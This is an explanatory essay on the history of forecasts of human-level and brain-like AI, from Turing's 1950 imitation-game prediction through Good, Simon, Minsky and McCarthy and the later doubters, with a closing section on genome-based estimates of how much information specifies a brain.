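# How Long It Takes to Build Human-Level, Brain-Like AI: Past Estimates and Why They Missed

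## What is being forecast, and when a forecast counts as wrong

People have been estimating how long it will take to build a machine that thinks as well as a human brain since 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing published the first well-known forecast. Many of the early dates passed without such a machine. In the last few years, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have often done particular things, such as proving a famous theorem, long before forecasters expected them to. These two kinds of error are hard to compare because the forecasters often had different events in mind, and because a bare date such as "2040" can mean several things.

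### The goal and its several names

Human-level AI means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people. This definition is loose, and forecasters have made it more precise in different ways. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for a system that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied the forecasts in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, made this measurable. He required the machine to match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost.

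Muehlhauser pointed out that those numbers can be adjusted. Someone interested in unemployment might ask for 70% of occupations at the cost of a human worker, while someone worried about losing control of AI might care only about a few jobs, such as AI research and computer security, at any price. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses the same term, HLMI, for a much higher bar, which is reached when unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. With any bar of this sort, a machine that has just become adequate at the last occupation on the list will probably be far better than people at most of the others, so "human-level" mainly describes the abilities that were slowest to develop.

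Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a near-synonym for human-level AI, has no agreed definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has defined it both as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and as systems "generally smarter than humans", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI systems from 0 to 100% on the kinds of tests that psychologists give people. Fortune (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed in March 2026 to compare machines with people on ten mental faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition. Part of the difficulty is that "general" and "intelligent" are separate scales. As Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*,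 a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it) were general but barely articulate.

All these definitions concern what a machine can do, but "brain-like" describes how it works. A brain-like AI uses the same main learning and decision algorithms as the brain, whether its designers copied or reinvented them. Whole brain emulation copies the brain more closely, by running a detailed computer model of a particular scanned brain.

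AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) describes two researchers who interpreted the same interview question, about machines "roughly as good as humans", differently. Pei Wang took it to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, though perhaps with different abilities. Nils Nilsson took it to mean a machine that could do about 80% of human jobs. Their dates are therefore for different events, and in a short survey nobody would have noticed the difference.

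A machine could meet Nilsson's definition without meeting Wang's. Nerve cells originally inspired today's artificial neural networks, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* notes that backpropagation, the method for training them, did not come directly from neuroscience. Conversely, a program that learned exactly as a mouse does would be brain-like but no use in most jobs. An emulation might reproduce a person's mind without anyone understanding how that mind learns, and if it ran a thousand times too slowly, it would fail any definition that includes cost.

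Muehlhauser thinks forecasters should predict AI's abilities rather than its design, because economic incentives push more reliably towards a result than towards any one way of achieving it. Most forecasters have done so, but many of their arguments still start from the brain because it is the only working example of human-level intelligence.

### Two senses of compression

Some of those arguments depend on compression, which means describing something in fewer bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1). The word covers two ideas that are easy to confuse.

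A short set of instructions can produce a long result. The Python line `print("01" * 500000)` is 20 characters long and prints a million characters. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by instructions that short. For AI, the question is whether a fairly short description of how to learn can produce behaviour as complicated as a brain's.

The other idea is prediction. Suppose a text uses 32 different characters. Without prediction, a computer needs 5 bits to store each one, because 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. If a predictor assigns probability *p* to the character that actually follows, storing that character takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits. A character given a probability of one half takes 1 bit, a nearly certain one (such as the "u" after "q") takes almost none, and one given a probability below 1/32 takes more than 5. If the right character gets a probability of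 one half every time, a page of 1,000 characters shrinks from 5,000 bits to 1,000. The computer that reads the page back runs the same predictor, so the file only needs to store the information that the predictor doesn't supply.

Large language models train by predicting the next piece of text, so a model that predicts better also compresses better in this second sense. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that this prediction task is special because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. But compression in one sense doesn't guarantee compression in the other. A large language model is itself an enormous file, although the program that trained it is comparatively short.

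### Reading a forecast

When someone predicts human-level AI "by 2040", they may mean that it is more likely than not by then, or that it is almost certain. AI Impacts lists this ambiguity among the reasons people misread predictions. A fuller forecast attaches probabilities to years. Müller and Bostrom asked highly cited AI scientists for the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the middle answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070. A single date quoted from that survey could therefore differ by up to 46 years, depending on the probability chosen. People usually quote the 50% year. One person's 50% year is their median forecast, while the median for a group is the middle answer among its members. The forecast horizon is the number of years between making the forecast and the date it names.

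A forecast is too early if its date passes before the event happens, and too late if the event happens first. These terms are clearer than "optimistic" and "underestimated". People call a forecaster "optimistic" for expecting AI soon, even when that forecaster dreads it. "Underestimated" is more confusing because it can describe either error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, means that people underestimated the speed of progress, so their dates were too late, but a historian who writes that the pioneers of AI underestimated the problem means that their dates were too early.

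Probabilities have to be graded differently. A forecast that gives an event a 10% chance of happening by 2024 isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen, since the forecast implied that it probably wouldn't. But a grader can check a large batch of forecasts to see whether about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance took place. A common measure is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the result, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

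Few forecasts of human-level AI can be judged yet, and those that can are an unrepresentative sample. Suppose three people in 2010 predicted that it would arrive in 2020, 2030 and 2060. If it does not exist at the end of 2026, the first prediction was too early. The third may turn out to be decades too late, but nobody can know that until human-level AI arrives. Until then, every forecast that can be judged will have named too early a date, so the record will make forecasters seem more prone to predicting early dates than they were.

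That is one good reason to grade milestones, which are narrower achievements with a clear date, since they can show whether forecasts were too early or too late. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of proof in a language that a computer can check. A week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035, according to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By that account their forecast was eight or nine years too late. But milestones may measure less than people hoped. Musser recalls that when machines won at chess and then at Go, researchers redrew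 the line between machine and human and carried on.

### Grading Turing's forecast for 2000

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The man tries to pass as the woman, and the interrogator has to say which is which. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before, which is the strict reading of his test. His forecast used a looser reading, in which the machine has to win only three games in ten. He wrote that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ (a billion bits, or 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

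The hardware arrived in time, since an ordinary home computer in 2000 had a disk many times that size, but the program did not. On the loose reading, the first candidate is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot with the persona of a 13-year-old boy, which fooled a third of the judges at a contest in 2014. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and the psychologist Gary Marcus cite it as a case of exploiting gullible judges. If Goostman counts, Turing's date was about 14 years too early.

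*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports better evidence from 1,023 games in which students and paid volunteers chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at once. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy young person who used slang, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without the persona, they picked it 36% of the time, which is still above Turing's looser threshold of 30%. But that threshold is low, since ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, reached 23%.

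Jones and Bergen had no games between a man and a woman to compare with, so for the strict reading they used a baseline of 50%, the result of pure guessing. GPT-4.5 with its persona scored well above that. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a smaller test in Finnish, had a similar result. Its researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder, but the judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. If the first strict pass came in 2025, it took 75 years rather than the 50 Turing allowed.

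Some people would want a harder test than either. Interrogators in the 2025 study did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for derailing chatbots, so trained judges with more time might still identify the machine. But Turing only forecast how average judges would do in five minutes.

He also made a less often quoted prediction that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". That prediction missed its date too, and it still has not come true.

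### Whether the goal has already been reached

By late 2026, the best AI systems can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, write software and operate a computer on their own. Their abilities are uneven. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a set of research-level mathematics problems but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. People disagree about whether this amounts to human-level AI.

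*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published before Astra, makes the most careful case that it does. The argument is mostly about what standard to apply. Chen and colleagues argue that no individual person knows everything or can do every job, so it is unfair to ask that of a machine, and that a machine doesn't need a body or a human style of thinking. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, then expert work such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems, then revolutionary discoveries that very few people make. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues credited language models with the first two. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since strengthened their case. The mathematician Kit Yates, in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*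 (2026), expects people to remember it as the moment AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which high scores on known tests cannot establish. They add that similar behaviour can come from quite different processes. For example, pigeons can learn to pick out photographs containing people, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason as we do. This second objection counts against the claim that present AI is brain-like, but not against a forecast about which jobs machines can do. The first objection is more serious, although part of the support for it is out of date. They played down AI's mathematical results as rapid recombination of existing techniques on sometimes obscure problems, but they wrote that before the autumn's proofs. Their complaint that AI depends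 on people to formulate its tasks has held up better. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) is enthusiastic about the same proofs, but says that human researchers set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

The bolder claims of September 2026 add little to this. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived" with Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. Neither gave a test that would settle the matter, and both had money at stake. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Astra had just scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, using software that preserved its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% with the standard set-up. ARC Prize, the foundation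 that runs the test, declined to call it AGI. Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* replies that critics like Marcus keep raising their standard for AGI towards superintelligence.

Also in 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI within two to three years. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he has suggested an "Einstein Test" for it, which asks whether a system that knew only the physics of 1911 could arrive at general relativity. Most people would fail that test, so Hassabis and Chen could agree on every fact about today's machines and still disagree about whether AGI exists. Muehlhauser's standard of 95% of occupations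 is different again, and nobody has shown a machine that meets it. A 2016 forecast of "AGI within ten years" is therefore right by Chen's standard and too early by the other two, and if the forecaster didn't define AGI, it can't be graded.

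## The first estimates, 1950 to 1978

Turing estimated that it would take fifty years to build a machine that could pass as a person. Most estimates over the next 25 years were shorter, and the best known came from the mathematician I. J. Good and the AI pioneers Herbert Simon, Allen Newell, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy. Writers still quote these estimates to show that AI researchers always promise too much. Most of the dates were wrong, but the original texts also give reasons for them, and some of those reasons have held up better.

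### Sixty programmers for fifty years

Turing expected little difficulty with the engineering. Parts of the computers of 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, so he thought the machines probably needed only more memory, not more speed. To estimate how much, he started from the brain's storage capacity, estimates of which ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end, supposed that most of it held visual impressions, and said he would be surprised if the imitation game took more than 10⁹ digits, at least against a blind opponent. That was about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer he worked with, which stored about 165,000 digits.

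Somebody then had to fill that memory with a program. Turing wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, and he worked out how many people like himself the job would need:

60 people × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years = 1,095,000,000 digits

That is just over 10⁹, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Turing took the fifty years as given and calculated the workforce, so by the same arithmetic 600 people could have finished in five years. The calculation also assumes that the programmers know what to write. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable".

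His quicker method was to program a child's mind and teach it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so the starting program would be short. Teaching it would take about as much work as bringing up a human child. To find a good starting program, an experimenter would try one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this search to evolution, but expected it to be faster because an experimenter who finds a weakness can look for its cause. He did not estimate how long the search would take.

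He had already taught one such machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to count the experiment a success. He pointed out that teaching by rewards and punishments alone would be slow, because each one conveys so little information. The teacher would also need to give instructions in some language, and would often have little idea of what was going on inside the machine. Today's language models also start from a short program and become something nobody fully understands. Their training is much less like a child's education than what he proposed, because it uses far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

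### Good's moving date

Good, a cryptologist who worked for the Royal Navy's scientific service, gave his first estimate near the end of a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Perceptrons were early artificial neural networks that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to tell shapes apart. Good offered an estimate because anyone deciding how much to spend on artificial brains had to guess the chance of success. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which is 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989. The estimate assumed that such a brain would come within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not.

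Good saw the huge number of neurons (nerve cells) in the human cortex, about five billion by the estimate he used, as a reason to doubt an early date. He also saw reasons to expect one. He thought that electronic parts might be a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and that a designer could select improvements intelligently, whereas evolution had worked blindly. Programs on ordinary computers had also had some limited success. The figure of twenty does not follow from these considerations. Good knew that the evidence from perceptrons was thin too. The first contribution he credited to Rosenblatt was choosing a good name, Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and nobody had properly reported the experiments.

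Three years later, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, named a single year, 1978, and put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. This time he reasoned from evolution. It took billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms appeared only in the last million or so, so he concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine baby would cost many times more than the lizard, but a baby Newton would cost only a few per cent more than an ordinary baby, and once educated it could design its own successor. This is a reasonable argument about where the difficulty lies, but it gives no reason to expect a machine with a lizard's intelligence within sixteen years.

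Good also described what might happen if machines reached a ceiling, though he didn't expect them to. People might have to settle for machines with immense memory and a little intelligence. These would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired. That is a fair description of the chatbots of 2023.

In his 1965 monograph *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good discussed a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought it more likely than not that people would build one in the twentieth century. He expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network, do much of its work in parallel, and learn from experience much as a child does, without its designers needing a detailed theory of meaning. He also suggested that its artificial neurons might communicate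 by miniature radio. Large language models don't use radio this way, but they fit most of his description.

Good's *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) gave a date of about 1994, give or take ten years, for an ultraintelligent machine. His earlier central dates were 1979 and then 1978, so the wait he expected had grown from twenty years in 1959 to twenty-four in 1970. The 1979 date was for a useful artificial brain rather than an ultraintelligent one, but he expected little delay between the two, since he thought that doubling the cost of a machine with ordinary human intelligence would probably make it ultraintelligent.

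### Ten years to the chess championship

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk, written with Allen Newell, at a banquet for specialists in operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations should operate. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, argued that the field had so far handled only problems that someone could state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most of an executive's decisions are different, because the goal may be vague, as in judging a school system, or there may be no workable procedure. People handle such decisions with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and Simon and Newell believed that computers had begun to do the same.

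Their evidence was a short list of programs. The one they wrote with J. C. Shaw found proofs of mathematical theorems. Others could tell an O from an A, design small electric motors, play a fair game of checkers or compose counterpoint in the style of Palestrina. Simon warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few". He then made four predictions for the next ten years, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). A computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them.

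IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, thirty years after the predicted date. The theorem prediction is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as important and how much human help to allow. In 1976, nine years after the deadline, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, but they devised the argument and the machine checked the cases. Claude had a larger part in the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 59 years after the deadline, though a mathematician guided the work. The music prediction has no agreed test. The psychology prediction could hardly fail, since many psychological theories were already qualitative statements.

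Simon also said that machines would be able to handle the same range of problems as humans "in a visible future". This was the closest he came in 1957 to forecasting human-level AI, and he gave no date.

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon made his famous prediction in 1960, when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually quote the sentence without its context. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, for instance, lists it as a 1965 forecast for 1985. Muehlhauser read the original passage and found that Simon was working out which jobs people would hold in 1980.

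Simon's answer relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker should specialise where their relative advantage is greatest, or their relative disadvantage smallest. He expected people to keep work that involved handling rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, and some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore questions whether Simon meant human-level AI.

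The context shows that Simon was forecasting what machines would be able to do, not the end of human work. When a person and a machine can both do a job, comparative advantage can determine who does it, so people might keep driving bulldozers even if machines could drive them too. On this reading, Simon forecast ability regardless of price, which is an easier target than the AI Impacts version of HLMI, but his date was still much too early. His guess about which jobs would last has been more accurate. In 2026 machines prove theorems, while people still do most of the building, nursing and repair work.

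### Minsky, McCarthy and the Life article

In 1961, when he was 33, Marvin Minsky said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He died in 2016. He did not see the computers of the day as a serious obstacle. At a panel discussion that year, he said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. According to a figure Muehlhauser cites, a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone does arithmetic about 2.9 million times faster than a 704.

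Minsky was firmer in 1967. He wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He cited programs that learned games, solved non-numerical problems in mathematics and handled sentences in ordinary language. If a generation is thirty years, his deadline was 1997. A computer beat the world chess champion that year, but machines still couldn't do most other kinds of intellectual work.

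The forecast most often attributed to Minsky is more extreme, and he denied making it. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quotes him as predicting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would then become a genius within months. Other researchers thought this was a little wishful and told Darrach "give us 15 years".

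Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives good reasons to doubt the article. Bert Raphael, one of the scientists who worked on the robot, complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said his team never demonstrated anything for Darrach because it was changing computer systems, yet the article opens with a detailed account of the robot pushing a ramp up to a platform. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to the AI historian Daniel Crevier, it could barely get down a straight corridor.

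So the quotation shouldn't count as Minsky's forecast. We can be less sure that he was cautious in 1970. He later recalled sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years" of hard work, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this dates from 1981. The 1967 passage suggests that he didn't expect it to take centuries.

In McCarthy's own version, from 1977, AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years", which meant arriving between 1982 and 2477. His recipe was "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. His longest wait was a hundred times his shortest, while the longest in Good's 1959 estimate was a little over twice the shortest. McCarthy's range was too wide to plan from, but it was a fair way to express ignorance of how many ideas were still missing.

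McCarthy had probably been bolder when he was younger. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 2006 McCarthy explained the disappointing results of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched the field, by saying that "AI is harder than we thought".

### The doubters

Minsky and McCarthy did not convince Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, at the 1961 panel. He agreed that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain, if a brain is a machine. But somebody would first have to describe the brain exactly, and nobody knew its circuits in detail. Computers were good at long calculations but poor at recognising patterns and using judgment. Shannon suspected that the last two needed a different kind of computer, one that spread each function over many components,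 and he warned that it might be very hard to invent.

Two years later he expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from artificial neural networks in that time without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. The networks of 1963 had at most a few thousand artificial cells, compared with the ten billion he attributed to the brain (the modern count is 86 billion). He thought a machine would need at least a primitive notion of meaning to produce first-rate translations. He also thought the problem of machines outsmarting people and taking over was far off and might never arise.

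Muehlhauser rightly judges these expectations reasonable in hindsight. Shannon's computer, with its functions spread over many components, sounds much like a modern neural network. But engineers built such networks on digital hardware and trained them without first working out the brain's wiring, so they didn't need the exact description he asked for. Shannon also observed that forecasters tend to extrapolate in straight lines while technology grows exponentially, which makes their predictions too conservative. Many forecasters in the 2020s made this mistake.

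John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, told the same panel that he was no expert on computers. McCarthy called Pierce's picture of the field "static". Minsky bet that a 704 could read print faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. "These are nice bets," Pierce replied, "but how long do we have to wait?" He offered no date himself. McCarthy was right that the limits of the 1961 programs would not last, but a forecast needed an answer to Pierce's question, and no one on the panel could give one.

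Work on pattern recognition had already revealed part of the difficulty. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, quotes Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser of MIT, who noted that people often can't say how they classify what they see because the basis is "too complex to be specified explicitly". In those cases, a programmer couldn't write out the rules for a computer to follow.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI research of the time in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Muehlhauser expected to side with the AI researchers who had dismissed it, but after reading it he found its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Few AI researchers answered Dreyfus, and those who did often misrepresented him. His wording contributed to this, because he would call something impossible for a "digital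 computer" when he meant a computer running the hand-written symbolic programs of that period. Language models run on digital computers, so his literal claim was wrong, but they learn from examples, so they don't contradict his narrower criticism.

Some sceptics had much weaker arguments. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that Gödel's theorem ruled out machine intelligence. Under the theorem, any sufficiently powerful and consistent system of logic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing had already replied to that argument in 1950 that nobody had shown that human minds escape the same limits.

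Muehlhauser guesses that, as an outsider at the time, he might well have joined the optimists if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to them. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus. He concedes that he can't now read Dreyfus without knowing what happened next.

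### Why the dates stopped

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The collection of published predictions Muehlhauser examined has only three individual forecasts of it between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three relied on projections of computing power. The collection is incomplete, but several histories of the field also describe experts becoming more cautious.

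Funding cuts may help explain why researchers stopped predicting dates, but they can't be the whole reason. In 1966 an advisory committee found no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. A critical report by James Lighthill in 1973 led the British government to end support for AI research in all but two universities. The US military's research agency cut its funding at about the same time. But the AI historian Nils Nilsson calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" because the promise of applications kept overall funding up, and researchers did not resume predicting dates in those years.

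Researchers had learned that their methods worked in carefully simplified settings and broke down outside them. Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT as a student in 1974, remembered the AI laboratory being in a state of "explosive growth" and wondering whether general intelligence could be far off. By the time he joined the laboratory a few years later, people had tried the same methods on larger problems, and the methods hadn't seemed to work. In a 1972 survey, computer scientists were already divided over whether human-level machines were decades away or more than half a century away. Many researchers turned to programs that did one specialised job.

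Those programs, called expert systems, produced the AI boom of the 1980s. Each applied rules taken from human specialists to a narrow kind of decision. One called R1 checked and completed orders for new computers at Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Some of the publicity did promise more. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the jacket of a book about it advertised machines that could reason and understand speech. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books replied by quoting what Simon and Newell had said 25 years earlier. But Muehlhauser read the coverage of the time and concluded that it was mostly about commercial products. A 1982 Fortune article opened by comparing genuine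 machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but most of it was about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Two years later the same writer noted that expert systems could not learn. Minsky and a colleague, Roger Schank, said that these systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

At a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, Drew McDermott warned that excessive expectations could end in an "AI winter", and asked his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public. Researchers were already worried about overselling existing programs, such as those that configured computer orders, so they had little reason to name a year for human-level AI.

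### What a quotation can show

The founders' statements are good evidence of what these few people assumed. Turing and Minsky both thought existing machines were nearly fast enough and programming was the obstacle. Good's forecasts also show that he changed his mind about the date.

These early predictions are poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believed. Most early publications on AI don't mention how long human-level AI would take, and people who expected it soon had more reason to write about it than people who didn't. Shannon said it was a long way off but gave no year, so his remark would never appear in a list of failed dates. Even Simon and Minsky were not predicting quite the same thing. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, was more guarded in 1960. He repeated an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant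 thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps fifteen years when people and computers would think best as partners, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

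## How much information it takes to specify a brain

Turing hoped that the starting program for a child's mind would be short, but he had little more than an impression of children to go on. Genetics has since provided better evidence, because a fertilised egg can grow into a person with a working brain, and we can calculate how much information its DNA holds. The amount is surprisingly small, and several writers have concluded that people could write an equivalent program fairly soon. They are probably right that a short program exists, but how long it would take to find is a separate question, and both sides of the argument have often confused the two.

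### From base pairs to lines of code

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so recording it takes 2 bits:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits = 775 million bytes

That is 775 megabytes, far less than a list of the brain's connections would take. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador assumes 100 billion neurons with a thousand connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so the whole list needs 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes. That is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold, even if every base pair described only wiring.

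A very small brain's full wiring table can fit in the animal's genome. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of which ones connect to which needs only about 90,000 bits (302 × 302). Its genome holds about 200 million bits, as Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. Human DNA has no room for such a table, so it must contain rules for growing the connections instead. These rules can be very short. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size, though a grid that simple couldn't do much.

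In 2010 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used the size of the genome to estimate how many lines of code it would take to specify a brain. He started with about 800 million bytes, said that removing redundancy could compress them to about 50 million, and assigned half of those to the brain. He equated the resulting 25 million bytes with a million lines of code. In an older essay, *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge, he had put the useful information in the whole genome at 23 million bytes, less than the size of Microsoft Word.

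Kurzweil described the compression as lossless, meaning that a computer could recover the original exactly. But ordinary compression programs shrink human DNA far less than he claimed, so his figure depends on discarding most of the genome as irrelevant. His main point doesn't need the reduction, because even the full 775 megabytes is tiny compared with the information in the brain's wiring.

### Myers's objection

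The biologist P. Z. Myers thought the calculation was worthless. He wrote *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* in response to a press report that Kurzweil expected people to reverse-engineer the brain within a decade. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote. The program, in his view, is development, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would come to about 12 bytes by Kurzweil's method. Nobody could work out what RHEB does from those 12 bytes, and biologists had to discover by experiment how it interacts with other proteins and helps regulate cell growth.

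Myers also predicted that in 2020 nobody would be able to give a computer an unknown protein sequence and get back a complete description of the protein's functions. He was right, although late that year Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the narrower problem of predicting a protein's shape.

Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, not one, and that he meant understanding the brain's basic principles. He had never proposed to read the design from the DNA, and had mentioned the genome only to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He claimed that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) accepted the clarification but still called this inference "profoundly problematic" because of how brains develop.

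Myers compared the genome to an Intel processor in his second article, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). He argued that counting a chip's transistors doesn't show how much information went into the operating systems and games that run on it. He added that the cortex may repeat similar elements, but each neuron is "as unique as a snowflake", and the genome doesn't specify the differences.

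Kurzweil was describing the brain before experience, so the processor comparison doesn't refute his claim. It is a good argument against the idea that 25 megabytes could describe an educated adult, because much of what an adult knows comes from outside the genome, just as the games came from programmers outside the chip. The snowflakes don't refute his claim either. A short instruction to vary neurons at random is enough to produce differences that come from chance, and an AI could get any that come from experience through experience of its own.

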